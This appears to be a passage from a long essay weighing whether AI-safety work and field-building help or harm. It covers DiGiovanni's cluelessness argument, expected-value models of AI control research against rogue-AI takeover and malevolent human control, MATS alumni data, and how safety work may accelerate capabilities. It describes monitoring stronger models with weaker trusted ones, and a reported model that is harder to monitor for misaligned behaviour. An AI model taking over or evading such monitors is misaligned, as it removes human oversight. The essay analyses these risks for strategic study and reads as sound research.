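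How much finding one danger should change people's view of the considerations they haven't discovered depends on how they found it. Suppose they had thought there was a 50% chance that the undiscovered considerations were mostly bad. If they were three times as likely to find this danger in that case as in the opposite case, the chance should rise to 75%. If they were equally likely to find it either way, because people in their circle always look for dangers, it should stay at 50%. Nobody knows the true ratio. What occurs to people depends on their interests, chance conversations, and what the first members of their community happened to care about. It also depends on temperament, since people who like to act tend to think of reasons for acting and people who dislike risk tend to think of reasons against it.

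The other reason is that the outcomes people have thought of remain vague. One could try to avoid the catch-all by dividing all possible futures according to a few features, such as whether anyone solves the alignment problem and how hard it is to tell whether an AI system is sentient. But each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of categories, so twenty features produce more than a million, and people can think carefully about only a few. Suppose we knew that sentience was hard to detect, that most people wanted tight control over AI systems, and that misaligned systems cooperated more with people who treated them well. The campaign for digital minds might then prevent an atrocity and encourage cooperation, or it might weaken the controls that keep humans safe. We still would not know from those three facts which effect was larger.

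Everyday decisions involve some unawareness too. A doctor who prescribes a common antibiotic cannot give exact probabilities for all its effects and may never have heard of some of them. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks such unawareness rarely changes which option is best, because we understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a long record of success in similar cases. We have no such understanding or record when it comes to the total value of the future, which may depend on how superintelligent systems behave. People trying to improve it have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

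The difference is therefore one of degree, and it isn't obvious where work on AI falls. Companies and governments are fairly familiar, so we can predict to some extent how they would respond to a new safety technique in the next few years. We know much less about what would happen in the thousands of years after a lock-in event. To choose a strategy for influencing a lock-in event, we have to judge both.

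### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

Someone who wants to influence a lock-in event has to be right about which end state is better and about whether their work will help bring it about. DiGiovanni, who credits the distinction to Anni Leskelä, calls these outcome robustness and implementation robustness. A strategy has outcome robustness if the ranking of the end states holds under every reasonable way of filling in their details. It has implementation robustness if it moves the world toward the intended end state without raising the risk of a worse one enough to cancel the gain.

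For example, a city might want fewer people to die in house fires. Almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths would be better, so the goal is outcome-robust. But requiring heavy fireproof doors might either slow the fire or trap people inside, so the rule also needs to be implementation-robust. The city could test this by comparing deaths in buildings with and without the doors.

DiGiovanni doubts both in the case of AI. For people alive today, a future under human control would surely be better than one under misaligned AI. From the impartial standpoint this is less clear, because the survival of our own species has no special weight and the comparison depends on what each side would do with the space it settled. The humans in control could be tolerant people who think carefully about what is valuable, or people who never reconsider their prejudices. Misaligned AI systems might create nothing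 of value, or they might create many minds that live well. It could also matter how each side would treat alien civilisations.

Implementation could fail in two ways. The work might make the event it aims to prevent more likely, for example if new safety measures lead AI companies to take misalignment less seriously. Or it might reduce that risk but increase another, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. A strategy with a bad side effect can still succeed if the intended benefit outweighs it, or if the side effects are good on balance. DiGiovanni claims that we cannot tell whether either is true.

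### A case with three end states

A short example in DiGiovanni's essay on cause prioritisation shows how implementation can fail even if we know a great deal. There are three possible end states, which are benevolent human control (worth *B*), rogue AI (worth *R*) and malevolent human control (worth *M*). Everyone agrees that benevolent control is best and malevolent control worst. An intervention moves 10% of the probability from rogue AI to benevolent control, and 1% from rogue AI to malevolent control. The change in expected value is:

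0.10(*B* − *R*) + 0.01(*M* − *R*)

With *B* = 1 and *R* = 0, this comes to 0.10 + 0.01*M*. The intervention is worth +0.05 if *M* is −5 and −0.10 if *M* is −20. The two effects cancel at *M* = −10, because the good shift is ten times as likely as the bad one.

The example assumes exact probabilities and an agreed ranking, so only the badness of the worst state is left to dispute. Whether −20 is a reasonable value depends partly on ethics. If a malevolent regime could create at most as much suffering as a benevolent one could create happiness, and the two count equally, *M* could be no lower than −1 and the intervention would clearly be good. A value of −20 requires believing either that extreme suffering counts for much more than happiness or that a malevolent regime might create far more suffering than a benevolent one could create happiness. Negative utilitarians, whose view Brian Tomasik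 discussed in connection with making humanity wiser, accept the first claim.

Work that keeps humans in control of AI without affecting which humans have that control has roughly this structure. It prevents a takeover by AI systems, but also makes it possible for a dictator to use them. For people who consider a permanent dictatorship many times worse than a takeover, the small chance of helping a dictator could outweigh the benefit of preventing a takeover. Most others would reach that conclusion only if they thought this chance was much higher than in the example.

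### The AI control case study

DiGiovanni also works through a longer example about AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. For instance, a company might use a weaker but trusted system to monitor a stronger one. The example has four end states. In the first three, a civilisation from Earth locks in its values and then settles space. The fourth, "other", covers everything else, including catastrophes that prevent anyone from leaving Earth.

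In the model, control research can change how likely each end state is but not how good it would be. The research's total effect is the change in each end state's probability multiplied by that state's value, summed over all four states. DiGiovanni gives a range of guesses for each number, on a scale where the value of rogue AI lies between 0 and 1.

| End state | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
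| Rogue AI | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent human control | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent human control | whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni then picks three pairs of cases from these ranges, and in each pair a change in the assumptions turns a benefit into a harm. In the first pair, control research lowers the probability of rogue AI by two percentage points. One of these goes to benevolent control, 0.9 to "other" and 0.1 to malevolent control. Rogue AI is worth 0.7, malevolent control −0.2 and "other" 0. If benevolent control is worth 2, the total is:

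−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If benevolent control is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122.

DiGiovanni presents this pair as a failure of outcome robustness, because benevolent control is better than rogue AI in one case and worse in the other. But implementation matters here too, because only half the probability the research takes from rogue AI goes to benevolent control. The research therefore does harm unless benevolent control is worth at least 1.42, about twice as much as rogue AI. If benevolent control were worth 1, for example, the research would still do harm, even though benevolent control would be clearly better than rogue AI.

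The second pair of cases differs in whether the research makes rogue AI more or less likely. Rogue AI is now worth 0, benevolent control 0.6, malevolent control −0.1 and "other" 0.5. In both cases the research makes benevolent control one percentage point more likely and malevolent control half a point more likely. If it also makes rogue AI half a point less likely, the total is +0.0005. If it makes rogue AI half a point more likely, and "other" correspondingly less likely, the total is −0.0045.

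In the third pair, the research lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.2 percentage points in both cases. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent control, but −0.0003 if four-fifths of it goes to "other", which in this pair is worse than rogue AI. The second case could arise if the research prevented a takeover but also intensified a race between countries that ended in a devastating war.

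DiGiovanni says these numbers come "out of thin air". So the case study shows that the sign is indeterminate if the ranges are this wide, but not that they should be. Someone who knows control research well might find it implausible that this research could raise the risk of a takeover by a whole percentage point when it could lower the risk by two at most. If they ruled out any increase, the second pair would no longer be a problem, though the other two still would be.

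The model also lets the values of the end states vary independently, so a low value for benevolent control can go with a high value for rogue AI. If both values depended mainly on the same thing, such as whether large civilisations in space tend to be happy, they would rise and fall together, which would rule out some of the combinations that make control research harmful. DiGiovanni describes independence as a simplification and invites others to build a more detailed model that does allow comparisons. He responds to the objection that the ranges are arbitrary by arguing that a single number would be even more arbitrary.

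### The case for direct work

DiGiovanni's conclusion is that trying to prevent an "obviously bad" event is, from the impartial standpoint, no better than doing nothing. In a 2026 summary, DiGiovanni divides the argument for it into three premises:

- **Normative premise:** To prefer one action to another for its overall consequences, we have to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
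- **Conceptual premise:** If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no grounds for expecting that value to be higher, lower or equal.
- **Empirical premise:** Our understanding is in fact that vague for any two actions.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill describe a general way to influence the far future. They define a persistent state as a set of conditions in which the world, once it gets there, can be expected to remain for an extremely long time. Suppose the world could soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other, and that we can make the better one more likely. The effect of our action would then last as long as the state does, instead of fading as other events occur. Greaves and MacAskill think that both extinction and rule by a superintelligent AI fit this description.

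Greaves and MacAskill's most solid example is asteroid detection. NASA's Spaceguard Survey began in 1996, and by 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. They estimate that every $100 reduced the risk of extinction by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, that reduction is worth 500 million lives. On a much more cautious estimate of 10¹⁴, it is worth 0.05 lives, twice the 0.025 that they estimate $100 of bed nets would save.

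For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would reduce the risk by 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, so each $100 would reduce it by 10⁻¹². Each $100 would therefore be worth 100 lives on the cautious estimate and a trillion on the main one. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports these figures, but even if the figures are a thousand times too optimistic, each $100 would still be worth a billion lives on the main estimate.

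Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the case for AI safety holds on many ethical views. Preventing extinction is extremely valuable only if it is bad for large numbers of happy people never to exist, and many philosophers deny that. But if a misaligned AI or a permanent dictatorship took over, there would probably be a large population anyway. Almost everyone, including people who expect the future to be bad overall, can agree that it would be good to improve those lives. This is a good argument that it matters which kind of lock-in happens, although it doesn't show which possible ruler would treat that population best.

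*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Christian Tarsney, 2023) examines in more detail the worry that effects on the distant future may fade before they add up to much. Longtermism here is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state that will last. Their value depends on how much better that state is, how much we can raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would otherwise have lasted.

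Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is to try to prevent an existential catastrophe, and the paper deliberately estimates this effect on the low side. The money would pay ten people to work for a year, which is about two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. If all that work could lower the risk by one percentage point, as the paper in effect assumes, the $1 million would lower it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

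Later events could wipe out the benefit. For example, humanity might survive this century but destroy itself in a later one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper calls these exogenous nullifying events. In the model where humanity eventually settles other star systems, preventing the catastrophe beats public health if the yearly chance of such an event is below about 0.000135, or one in 7,400. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

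### What the defenders and DiGiovanni disagree about

Tarsney assumes that a rational person gives every relevant possibility a precise probability, and so sets the conceptual premise aside. The paper also leaves out disagreement about the harmful side effects of longtermist work, to focus on whether we can predictably improve the far future. The model allows the effect on the probability of catastrophe to be negative, but Tarsney assumes that people would only consider the strategy if they judged the effect to be positive. DiGiovanni disputes that judgement. Tarsney's results show that a change to the far future could last long enough to matter, and this would apply equally to a harmful change.

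Greaves and MacAskill reject both the conceptual and the empirical premise. They think an ordinary calculation can include the possibilities we have not thought of as one more item, and that it would be too pessimistic to insist that "success is no more likely than counterproductivity" in work on AI safety. They also doubt that the range of reasonable expected values is very wide. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probability distributions would include one on which reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

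DiGiovanni replies that this greatly understates how badly such work could backfire. The size of the future makes this a serious objection. Suppose that on one admissible distribution, $1 billion of AI safety spending raises the risk of catastrophe by a tenth as much as Greaves and MacAskill think it would lower it. With 10²⁴ future beings, every $100 spent would then lose 100 billion lives in expectation. An intervention can also make things worse on balance even if it is more likely to help than to harm, as in the case with three end states, where it is ten times as likely to help.

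Greaves and MacAskill could answer that a distribution on which AI safety spending does harm overall is not reasonable. That answer would be persuasive for asteroid detection, which has few obvious ways to make a collision more likely or to start a war. It is less persuasive for AI safety, because the same researchers, companies and techniques can affect both how safe AI systems are and how soon powerful ones arrive. The empirical premise may therefore hold for much work on AI but not for some other work on lock-in events. Even asteroid detection would not satisfy someone who doubts that human survival is good from the impartial standpoint.

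Other defenders deny the normative premise. DiGiovanni attributes to the philosophers Richard Chappell and Andreas Mogensen the reply that some actions are obviously better than others, so an argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers that we cannot perceive which action has better consequences overall. We have to weigh the consequences, and they are too complex for us to trust an intuition about the result. But we are more confident that preventing human extinction would be better than we are of most philosophical premises. People who share that confidence can reasonably reject the argument before they know which premise is false, although this helps them only in clear cases. Few people have an equally strong intuition that one more AI control researcher makes the future better.

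There is also a more modest defence of best guesses. If our intuitions about which actions are better do even slightly better than chance, it seems we should follow them. DiGiovanni replies that successful short-term forecasts are only weak evidence that our intuitions work for the whole future, and that the intuitions may reflect our biases instead. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people also lack precise models and overlook things in ordinary decisions, and nobody concludes that they are clueless. DiGiovanni answers that cluelessness begins when the ranking of actions depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This principle is clear, but applying it requires judging which choices are arbitrary, and DiGiovanni and Ngo could judge that differently.

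DiGiovanni says that Carl Shulman, Matthew Adelstein and Joseph Carlsmith have argued that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe still looks best after accounting for even very speculative considerations. DiGiovanni thinks someone needs to spell out that case much more carefully.

People can investigate at least part of the disagreement by studying whether new safety techniques make AI companies complacent, and whether those techniques help the companies build more capable systems sooner. The answers would narrow the probability ranges in the control example, even if we remained just as unsure about the value of the end states. For someone who already thinks benevolent human control is much better than rogue AI, that could be enough to decide whether the work is worth doing.

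## How field-building may change the speed of AI development

Training people in AI safety could cause powerful AI to arrive sooner, which would leave less time to make it safe. This could happen through graduates who join AI companies, companies founded by people who worry about AI, safety techniques that also make AI more useful, and publicity about the dangers. Each route needs separate evidence, because a programme could prevent one but not the others.

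### Trainees who go on to build more capable AI

One commenter on Bergal's post says their big concern about capacity-building is that it leads people into "capabilities" research, the field's term for work that makes AI systems able to do more. The best data on how many people take this route come from MATS, which surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024. Those programmes ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 people who answered (a 46% response rate), 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Most of the rest were doing something else, such as postdoctoral research on another subject.

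The 1.4% is one person out of 72 respondents. MATS first published 7%, or five people, but corrected it because two of the five had not finished the programme by the cut-off date and two more had answered too late to be counted. Including those two late answers would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other alumni who also answered late. According to MATS, two of the three described work at Anthropic that involved pretraining. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is central to capabilities research.

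A MATS staff member has since given a less favorable figure in a comment on Bergal's post, saying that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. MATS also says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures cover the same people, about 10% work on capabilities.

The difference between 1.4% and 10% probably comes partly from who answered the survey. Someone who has left for a capabilities job has less reason to fill in a form from an alignment programme. The survey went to about 157 people. If 10% of them worked in capabilities, that would be about 16 people, only one of whom answered in time. After the survey, MATS began to look up where each alumnus worked, usually from public information, so it could also count people who ignore forms. The later figure also covers more cohorts and gives the early ones more time to change jobs. Finally,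 it counts only people with jobs, which excludes independent researchers who had yet to find an employer or didn't want one. Counted the same way, the 2024 survey found 35 people in safety for every one in capabilities.

A quick and partly subjective count of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, found about thirty people, or 4.5%, at leading AI companies outside the teams that explicitly work on safety. This falls between the earlier estimates, so 4% to 10% seems a reasonable guess for programmes of this kind, as long as safety teams at AI companies count as safety work.

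None of these figures shows how many people would have worked on capabilities anyway. MATS argued in a 2023 post that most would have worked on capabilities, or at least somewhere in AI, because the median participant was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have done instead, 21% mentioned working at a technology company outside alignment. Some of them might have ended up in capabilities, so the programme could even have reduced the number who did. But one respondent to the alumni survey would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

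MATS also tries to discourage people who mainly want a career in AI. It pays much less than an industry internship, asks applicants detailed questions about AI safety, and has advertised mostly through safety and effective altruism networks. These filters should be better at screening out people who never cared about the risks than people who care now but change their minds after two years at an AI company.

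### How many capabilities workers cancel out one safety worker

In the same 2023 post, MATS estimated that one more median participant working on safety would offset five to ten more median capabilities researchers. MATS argued that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that matter little for the most dangerous systems, and that safety research has more easy problems left. The commenter on Bergal's post put the "net-neutral ratio" of safety to capabilities researchers closer to 1:100, but added that 1:10 "isn't crazy".

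The ratio lists safety first, and the earlier estimate points the same way, so the claim is that a hundred extra capabilities researchers would do enough harm to cancel the good done by one extra safety researcher. The ratio is easy to misread to mean that a programme needs a hundred safety researchers to make up for one who went into capabilities.

If it takes *r* capabilities researchers to cancel one safety researcher's work, each capabilities researcher cancels 1/*r* of a safety researcher's work. For every nine MATS alumni with jobs in either area, eight in safety and one in capabilities, the net benefit is then the work of 8 − 1/*r* safety researchers. This is 7.99 if *r* is 100, and 7.8 if *r* is 5. The benefit disappears only if *r* falls to 1/8, when one capabilities researcher cancels the work of eight safety researchers.

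Another commenter's example helps explain how a ratio like 1:10 could arise. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven. This might be an improvement if what matters is the total safety work done before powerful AI arrives. If the time left is inversely proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, the programme multiplies the safety workforce by 1.5 and divides the time by 1.05, so the total rises by 43%. Near the starting point, one extra safety researcher raises the total by 0.1% and one extra capabilities researcher lowers it by 0.01%. Ten extra capabilities researchers therefore cancel out one extra safety researcher, because there were ten times as many capabilities researchers to begin with.

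In this model, only safety researchers benefit from having more time. Legislators, courts and the public also need time to prepare, and adding safety researchers does little to make up for the time they lose. The model also assumes that recruits are average, but two of the three people in the survey worked on pretraining at a leading company, and pretraining is much more relevant to powerful AI than image generation is. If such a person speeds up AI twenty times as much as the median capabilities researcher, then by the 2023 estimate they would offset the work of two to four safety researchers. At eight to one, MATS would still have a net benefit, though a smaller one than the headline ratios suggest.

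The companies could also have hired someone else. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year after an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. A company that can hire at that pace does not depend on safety programmes for its staff, so a graduate of one who joins the company speeds it up only by being better than the next candidate.

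On these numbers, the first route does not look like a strong objection to field-building. This depends on everyone in the safety column doing work that is good on balance, and on no single graduate mattering far more than the rest.

### AI companies founded by people who feared AI

A few founders mattered vastly more than the rest. Another commenter on Bergal's post argues that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, "loosely construed", a result of building capacity to reduce existential risk. The commenter isn't sure these companies should count, but says that if they do, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

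There is good evidence of a connection in all three cases. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Thiel's fund became an important early backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funded research on AI risk, also invested in DeepMind.

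In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk to say that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public through their later lawsuit. OpenAI launched that December. Anthropic's founders, who gave safety as one of their reasons for leaving OpenAI, started the company in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million.

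Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have exaggerated because Yudkowsky is a critic, but the earlier record also suggests that Yudkowsky had this influence.

So the ideas, conferences and money of people who worried about AI helped to create these companies. The kind of training programmes that funders support today played no part in creating at least the first two, because MATS and BlueDot started six years after OpenAI. It is also unclear how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of these companies, since Google had its own large deep learning group and someone else might have started a rival to it.

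One argument for founding a company like Anthropic was that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, discusses it in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd thinks the argument is weak for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because today's second-rank models are as capable as the leading models of a year or so ago and researchers are far from understanding them. It is stronger for research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, where new problems may appear only as models improve. Kidd also sees a case for a company that stays close behind the leaders and offers a safer product, since customers will rarely accept a much worse one. Regulators could then point to that company and ask why the others had not made the same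 effort.

That last argument holds only if the company keeps up with its competitors. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, observes that Anthropic focused less on commerce in its early days, but that a company needs revenue to attract the capital to build larger models. A founder's concern about safety may therefore do little to slow a company down once it is competing. Kidd says the race between the leading developers "seems very reckless", and considers slowing it a job for governments.

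Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, finds it plausible but not obvious that capacity-building has been net negative if the companies count among its effects. He argues that anyone who traces the companies back to early capacity-building should count its benefits just as broadly. In his view, these include the community's public record of having worried about the problem for a long time, for altruistic reasons, and its position as one of the few communities people now turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He thinks these benefits may outweigh the harm from acceleration.

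Bergal agrees with this. She thinks that without the companies and the movement, the world would have gained only a little time and faced the same dangers with less understanding of them. She also expects the acceleration from future programmes to be much smaller than any in the past, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for reasons unrelated to its risks.

Habryka is right that costs and benefits should be counted within the same boundaries, but we still wouldn't know which are larger. Nobody has measured how many months the companies took off the time remaining, or how valuable it is to have a community that people consult in a crisis. Bergal's point about the future is more useful to a donor, who cannot undo the founding of OpenAI. In 2010 a single investor could decide whether a company aiming at general AI existed, whereas a new programme today joins an industry that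 is already enormous.

Another such case could still occur. According to MATS, 10% of its alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded an active company or organisation in AI safety or security. Almost all of these will probably stay small or stick to their purpose. But Anthropic also began as a group of people who wanted to make AI safer, and nobody could have predicted what it became from the ratio of eight to one. MATS staff have said that one reason to choose participants carefully is to avoid helping people found "AI safety" projects that make AI easier to sell without reducing the risk.

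### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Even if every graduate stayed in safety research, their results could speed up AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others developed the method as safety work. It also helped turn models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT possible.

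Kidd argues that "all safety work is capabilities work", and compares AI to a plane on which capabilities researchers make the engine faster and safety researchers work on the steering. Once RLHF let the plane land where passengers wanted to go, more of them wanted to board, which brought in more money for the engine. On this view, it is hard to do safety work without also advancing capabilities, because people will pay for a system that does what they intend. The only alternative Kidd can imagine is a secret laboratory that has enormous resources and perfectly loyal staff, and releases nothing until the last moment.

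Kidd is "on the fence, 50-50" about whether RLHF was a mistake. The idea was already circulating, and he doubts others would have taken much longer to develop it. He also thinks the safety field was so small at the time that one or two more years before ChatGPT would have produced little extra research. After ChatGPT, the field grew and had better models to study. Researchers could look for coherent concepts inside them, test whether two models arguing against each other help a human judge, and run experiments on AI control. Kidd directs one of the programmes that grew in this period, so he saw the benefits first-hand and has some reason to rate them highly.

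A newer example is the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment research at Anthropic, calls a system that could do this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). It has to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research. Labenz finds the plan uncomfortably close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

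A new system improves the position only if it helps safety researchers more than capabilities researchers. Suppose that, in the model with 10,000 and 1,000 researchers, it makes both groups three times as fast. Safety researchers then do three times as much work per month but have a third as many months, so they gain nothing, and everyone who doesn't benefit from the system, such as a parliament, loses two-thirds of its time. Kidd takes the success of coding agents as evidence that an AI system can be useful without being dangerous, at least for software engineering. But an agent that writes code for safety experiments can usually write it for capabilities experiments too. People who think alignment depends on good research judgement would say that present systems are best at the work that both groups share.

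Another commenter on Bergal's post argues that some safety techniques work for present models but give no assurance about much more capable ones. These techniques make the current model safe enough to release, and the revenue helps fund the next one. If companies always release systems slightly more powerful than the techniques can handle, say at 110% of the safe level, then better techniques lead to more powerful systems that still exceed the safe level by the same proportion. In September 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* concerns that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour, which is the kind of gap between systems and safety techniques that the commenter describes. The commenter no longer holds the most extreme version of this view, that such work mostly backfires, but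 knows people who do.

Someone who accepted this argument would have to count many MATS alumni as working on capabilities rather than safety, and the eight-to-one ratio of safety to capabilities could become close to even. A more moderate conclusion is that the effect on the speed of AI development depends on the type of safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions adds directly to its commercial value. Tests for deception, such as Apollo's, could delay releases or hasten them. Interpretability research on older models probably has a smaller effect on speed, at least until someone finds a way to use it in training.

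### Warnings that advertise what AI could do

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes the fourth route in general terms as an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to an idea increases risk even if the idea is already public. Someone seeking power has many options to sort through, and can learn from a warning which one the experts take most seriously.

Bostrom's own book *Superintelligence* (2014), which explains why advanced AI could be catastrophic, may be an example. Altman recommended it in his February 2015 blog post, and ten months later he helped launch OpenAI. His email to Musk suggests how a warning can backfire. A reader who accepts that AI could be powerful enough to threaten everyone, and is sure someone will build it, may decide to build it first.

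80,000 Hours mentions critics who think the field has done harm by highlighting AI's economic potential. It also describes opposite effects, saying that concern about AI safety has helped to bring about export controls, international meetings and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A more dramatic case began on 9 September 2026, when an AI researcher called Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a surge of public attention to the risk in the following days, and say that the heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. Those calls may not lead to one, but it is hard to see the attention as mainly promoting AI.

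The advertising effect has probably also weakened with time. In 2015 few investors took general AI seriously, so a book that did could change what they funded. In 2023 a reader told MATS it no longer needed to worry about encouraging hype, because everyone already knew AI was the best field for money, influence or status. MATS largely agreed, and began to advertise on Twitter and YouTube. It kept its selection criteria because it expected a programme offering access to mentors at leading AI companies to attract people with no interest in the risks.

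Specific warnings may speed up AI development more than general ones. Everyone knows that AI is valuable, but fewer people know which technique would make it improve fastest. A public course that explains in detail how AI systems could automate AI research might still give someone an idea for speeding up development, while one that explains why AI might be dangerous now reveals little.

### How speed affects lock-in

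The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time there is before any lock-in event it might cause. Kidd gives the usual reasons for thinking this is dangerous: researchers have less time for critical technical work, and governments have less time to introduce policies. He would like the transition to take about ten years, with international agreement and careful companies.

The effect of faster AI development also depends on which period gets shorter. Suppose powerful AI will arrive in ten years. For the first eight years AI looks unimpressive, and the world does one unit of preparation a year. For the last two it is visibly powerful, and the world does ten units a year. The table shows how much preparation takes place under different changes to this scenario (all the numbers are invented).

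| Change | Slow years | Fast years | Total preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| Everything happens a year sooner | 7 | 2 | 27 |
| AI becomes impressive a year sooner but powerful AI arrives on the same date | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Only the final period is a year shorter | 8 | 1 | 18 |

Kidd's defence of RLHF is in effect that it removed a year of slow preparation, or even added a year of fast preparation. A critic could answer that ChatGPT also drew in the investment that is now shortening the final period, in which case RLHF belongs partly in the last row. The table also raises a problem for Bergal's argument that future acceleration will be small, because even if only a few days are lost, they now come from the period when people are preparing fastest.

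Field-building may still send very few people into capabilities research. If a programme adds ten average researchers to an industry of 10,000, and progress is proportional to the number of researchers, it shortens a remaining five years by about two days. If its graduates split between safety and capabilities work in the same ratio as MATS's, the programme would also produce eighty safety researchers, which seems worth the two days. But field-building could shorten the time by months if it led to a new AI company or a technique like RLHF.

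Some people think that slowing AI development could be dangerous. Kidd attributes to Christiano the argument that if research stopped while companies kept accumulating chips, progress would be faster when it resumed. Society would then have less time to adapt to each new system than if companies had released them gradually. Kidd finds this argument persuasive now that the chips exist. He also gives the reply that gradual release keeps investors interested, and that without their money perhaps nobody could build general AI.

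Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help reduce, such as pandemics, and it may change which company or country is ahead when a lock-in event occurs. For someone whose main goal is to prevent AI systems from taking control, these considerations probably don't outweigh the value of more time to prepare. From DiGiovanni's impartial standpoint this is less certain, because it would still be unclear whether the future people had prepared for was the better one.

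### Telling good programmes from bad

80,000 Hours has seen field-building backfire but thinks it succeeds much more often, and gives three reasons. Programmes mostly prompt people to think harder about their careers rather than push them down a particular path. People tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, so they are more likely to follow good suggestions than bad ones. And few people seem to give up on AI safety after one poor introduction, although 80,000 Hours admits that those who do are hard to survey.

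These are reasonable answers to the worry that a programme will give bad advice or put people off, but they are weaker against the worry that it will speed up AI development. A graduate can think carefully, reject the advice that doesn't fit, and still conclude that a well-paid job in pretraining suits them. Even if such cases are rare, a few of them may do most of the harm, as the history of the AI companies suggests.

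Habryka thinks one can tell in advance which programmes will do harm. He expects some capacity-building to be extremely good for the world and some to be extremely bad, partly because the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. As the best short version of a longer judgement, he suggests looking at the incentives people face in the places a programme sends them. He considers it a bad sign if those incentives favour building more powerful AI systems or gaining personal power, and a good sign if they mainly favour helping others understand what is happening and being accurate about it.

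Habryka's rule sorts people differently from the MATS data, which classify them by the kind of work they do. MATS counts a researcher on an AI company's safety team as a success, but salary, shares and colleagues may all give that researcher reasons to favour the company's growth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of the company's AI model, Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). His job description is safety work, but under Habryka's rule he is at least a doubtful case, whatever his intentions. MATS says that more than 200 of its alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Because this total combines AI companies with other organisations, it does not show how many alumni pass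 Habryka's test.

One drawback of the rule is that if nobody who cared about safety worked at the leading companies, the people who worried least would decide when a model was ready for release. Habryka also allows for exceptions, since some organisations and people will have the opposite effect from others of their type. He says he would be happy to register predictions about whole classes of programme. Funders could check part of such a prediction by publishing, for each programme they support, how many graduates work at AI companies, on which teams, and what they did before.

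## How field-building may change who controls AI and whose values last

Even if people never lose control of AI, it will matter a great deal which people control it. A small group could use obedient AI systems to rule permanently, or a whole society could build its current mistakes into systems that outlast it. Both would be lock-in events, and a programme that trains people to prevent an AI takeover could make either more or less likely.

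### Central control and secrecy

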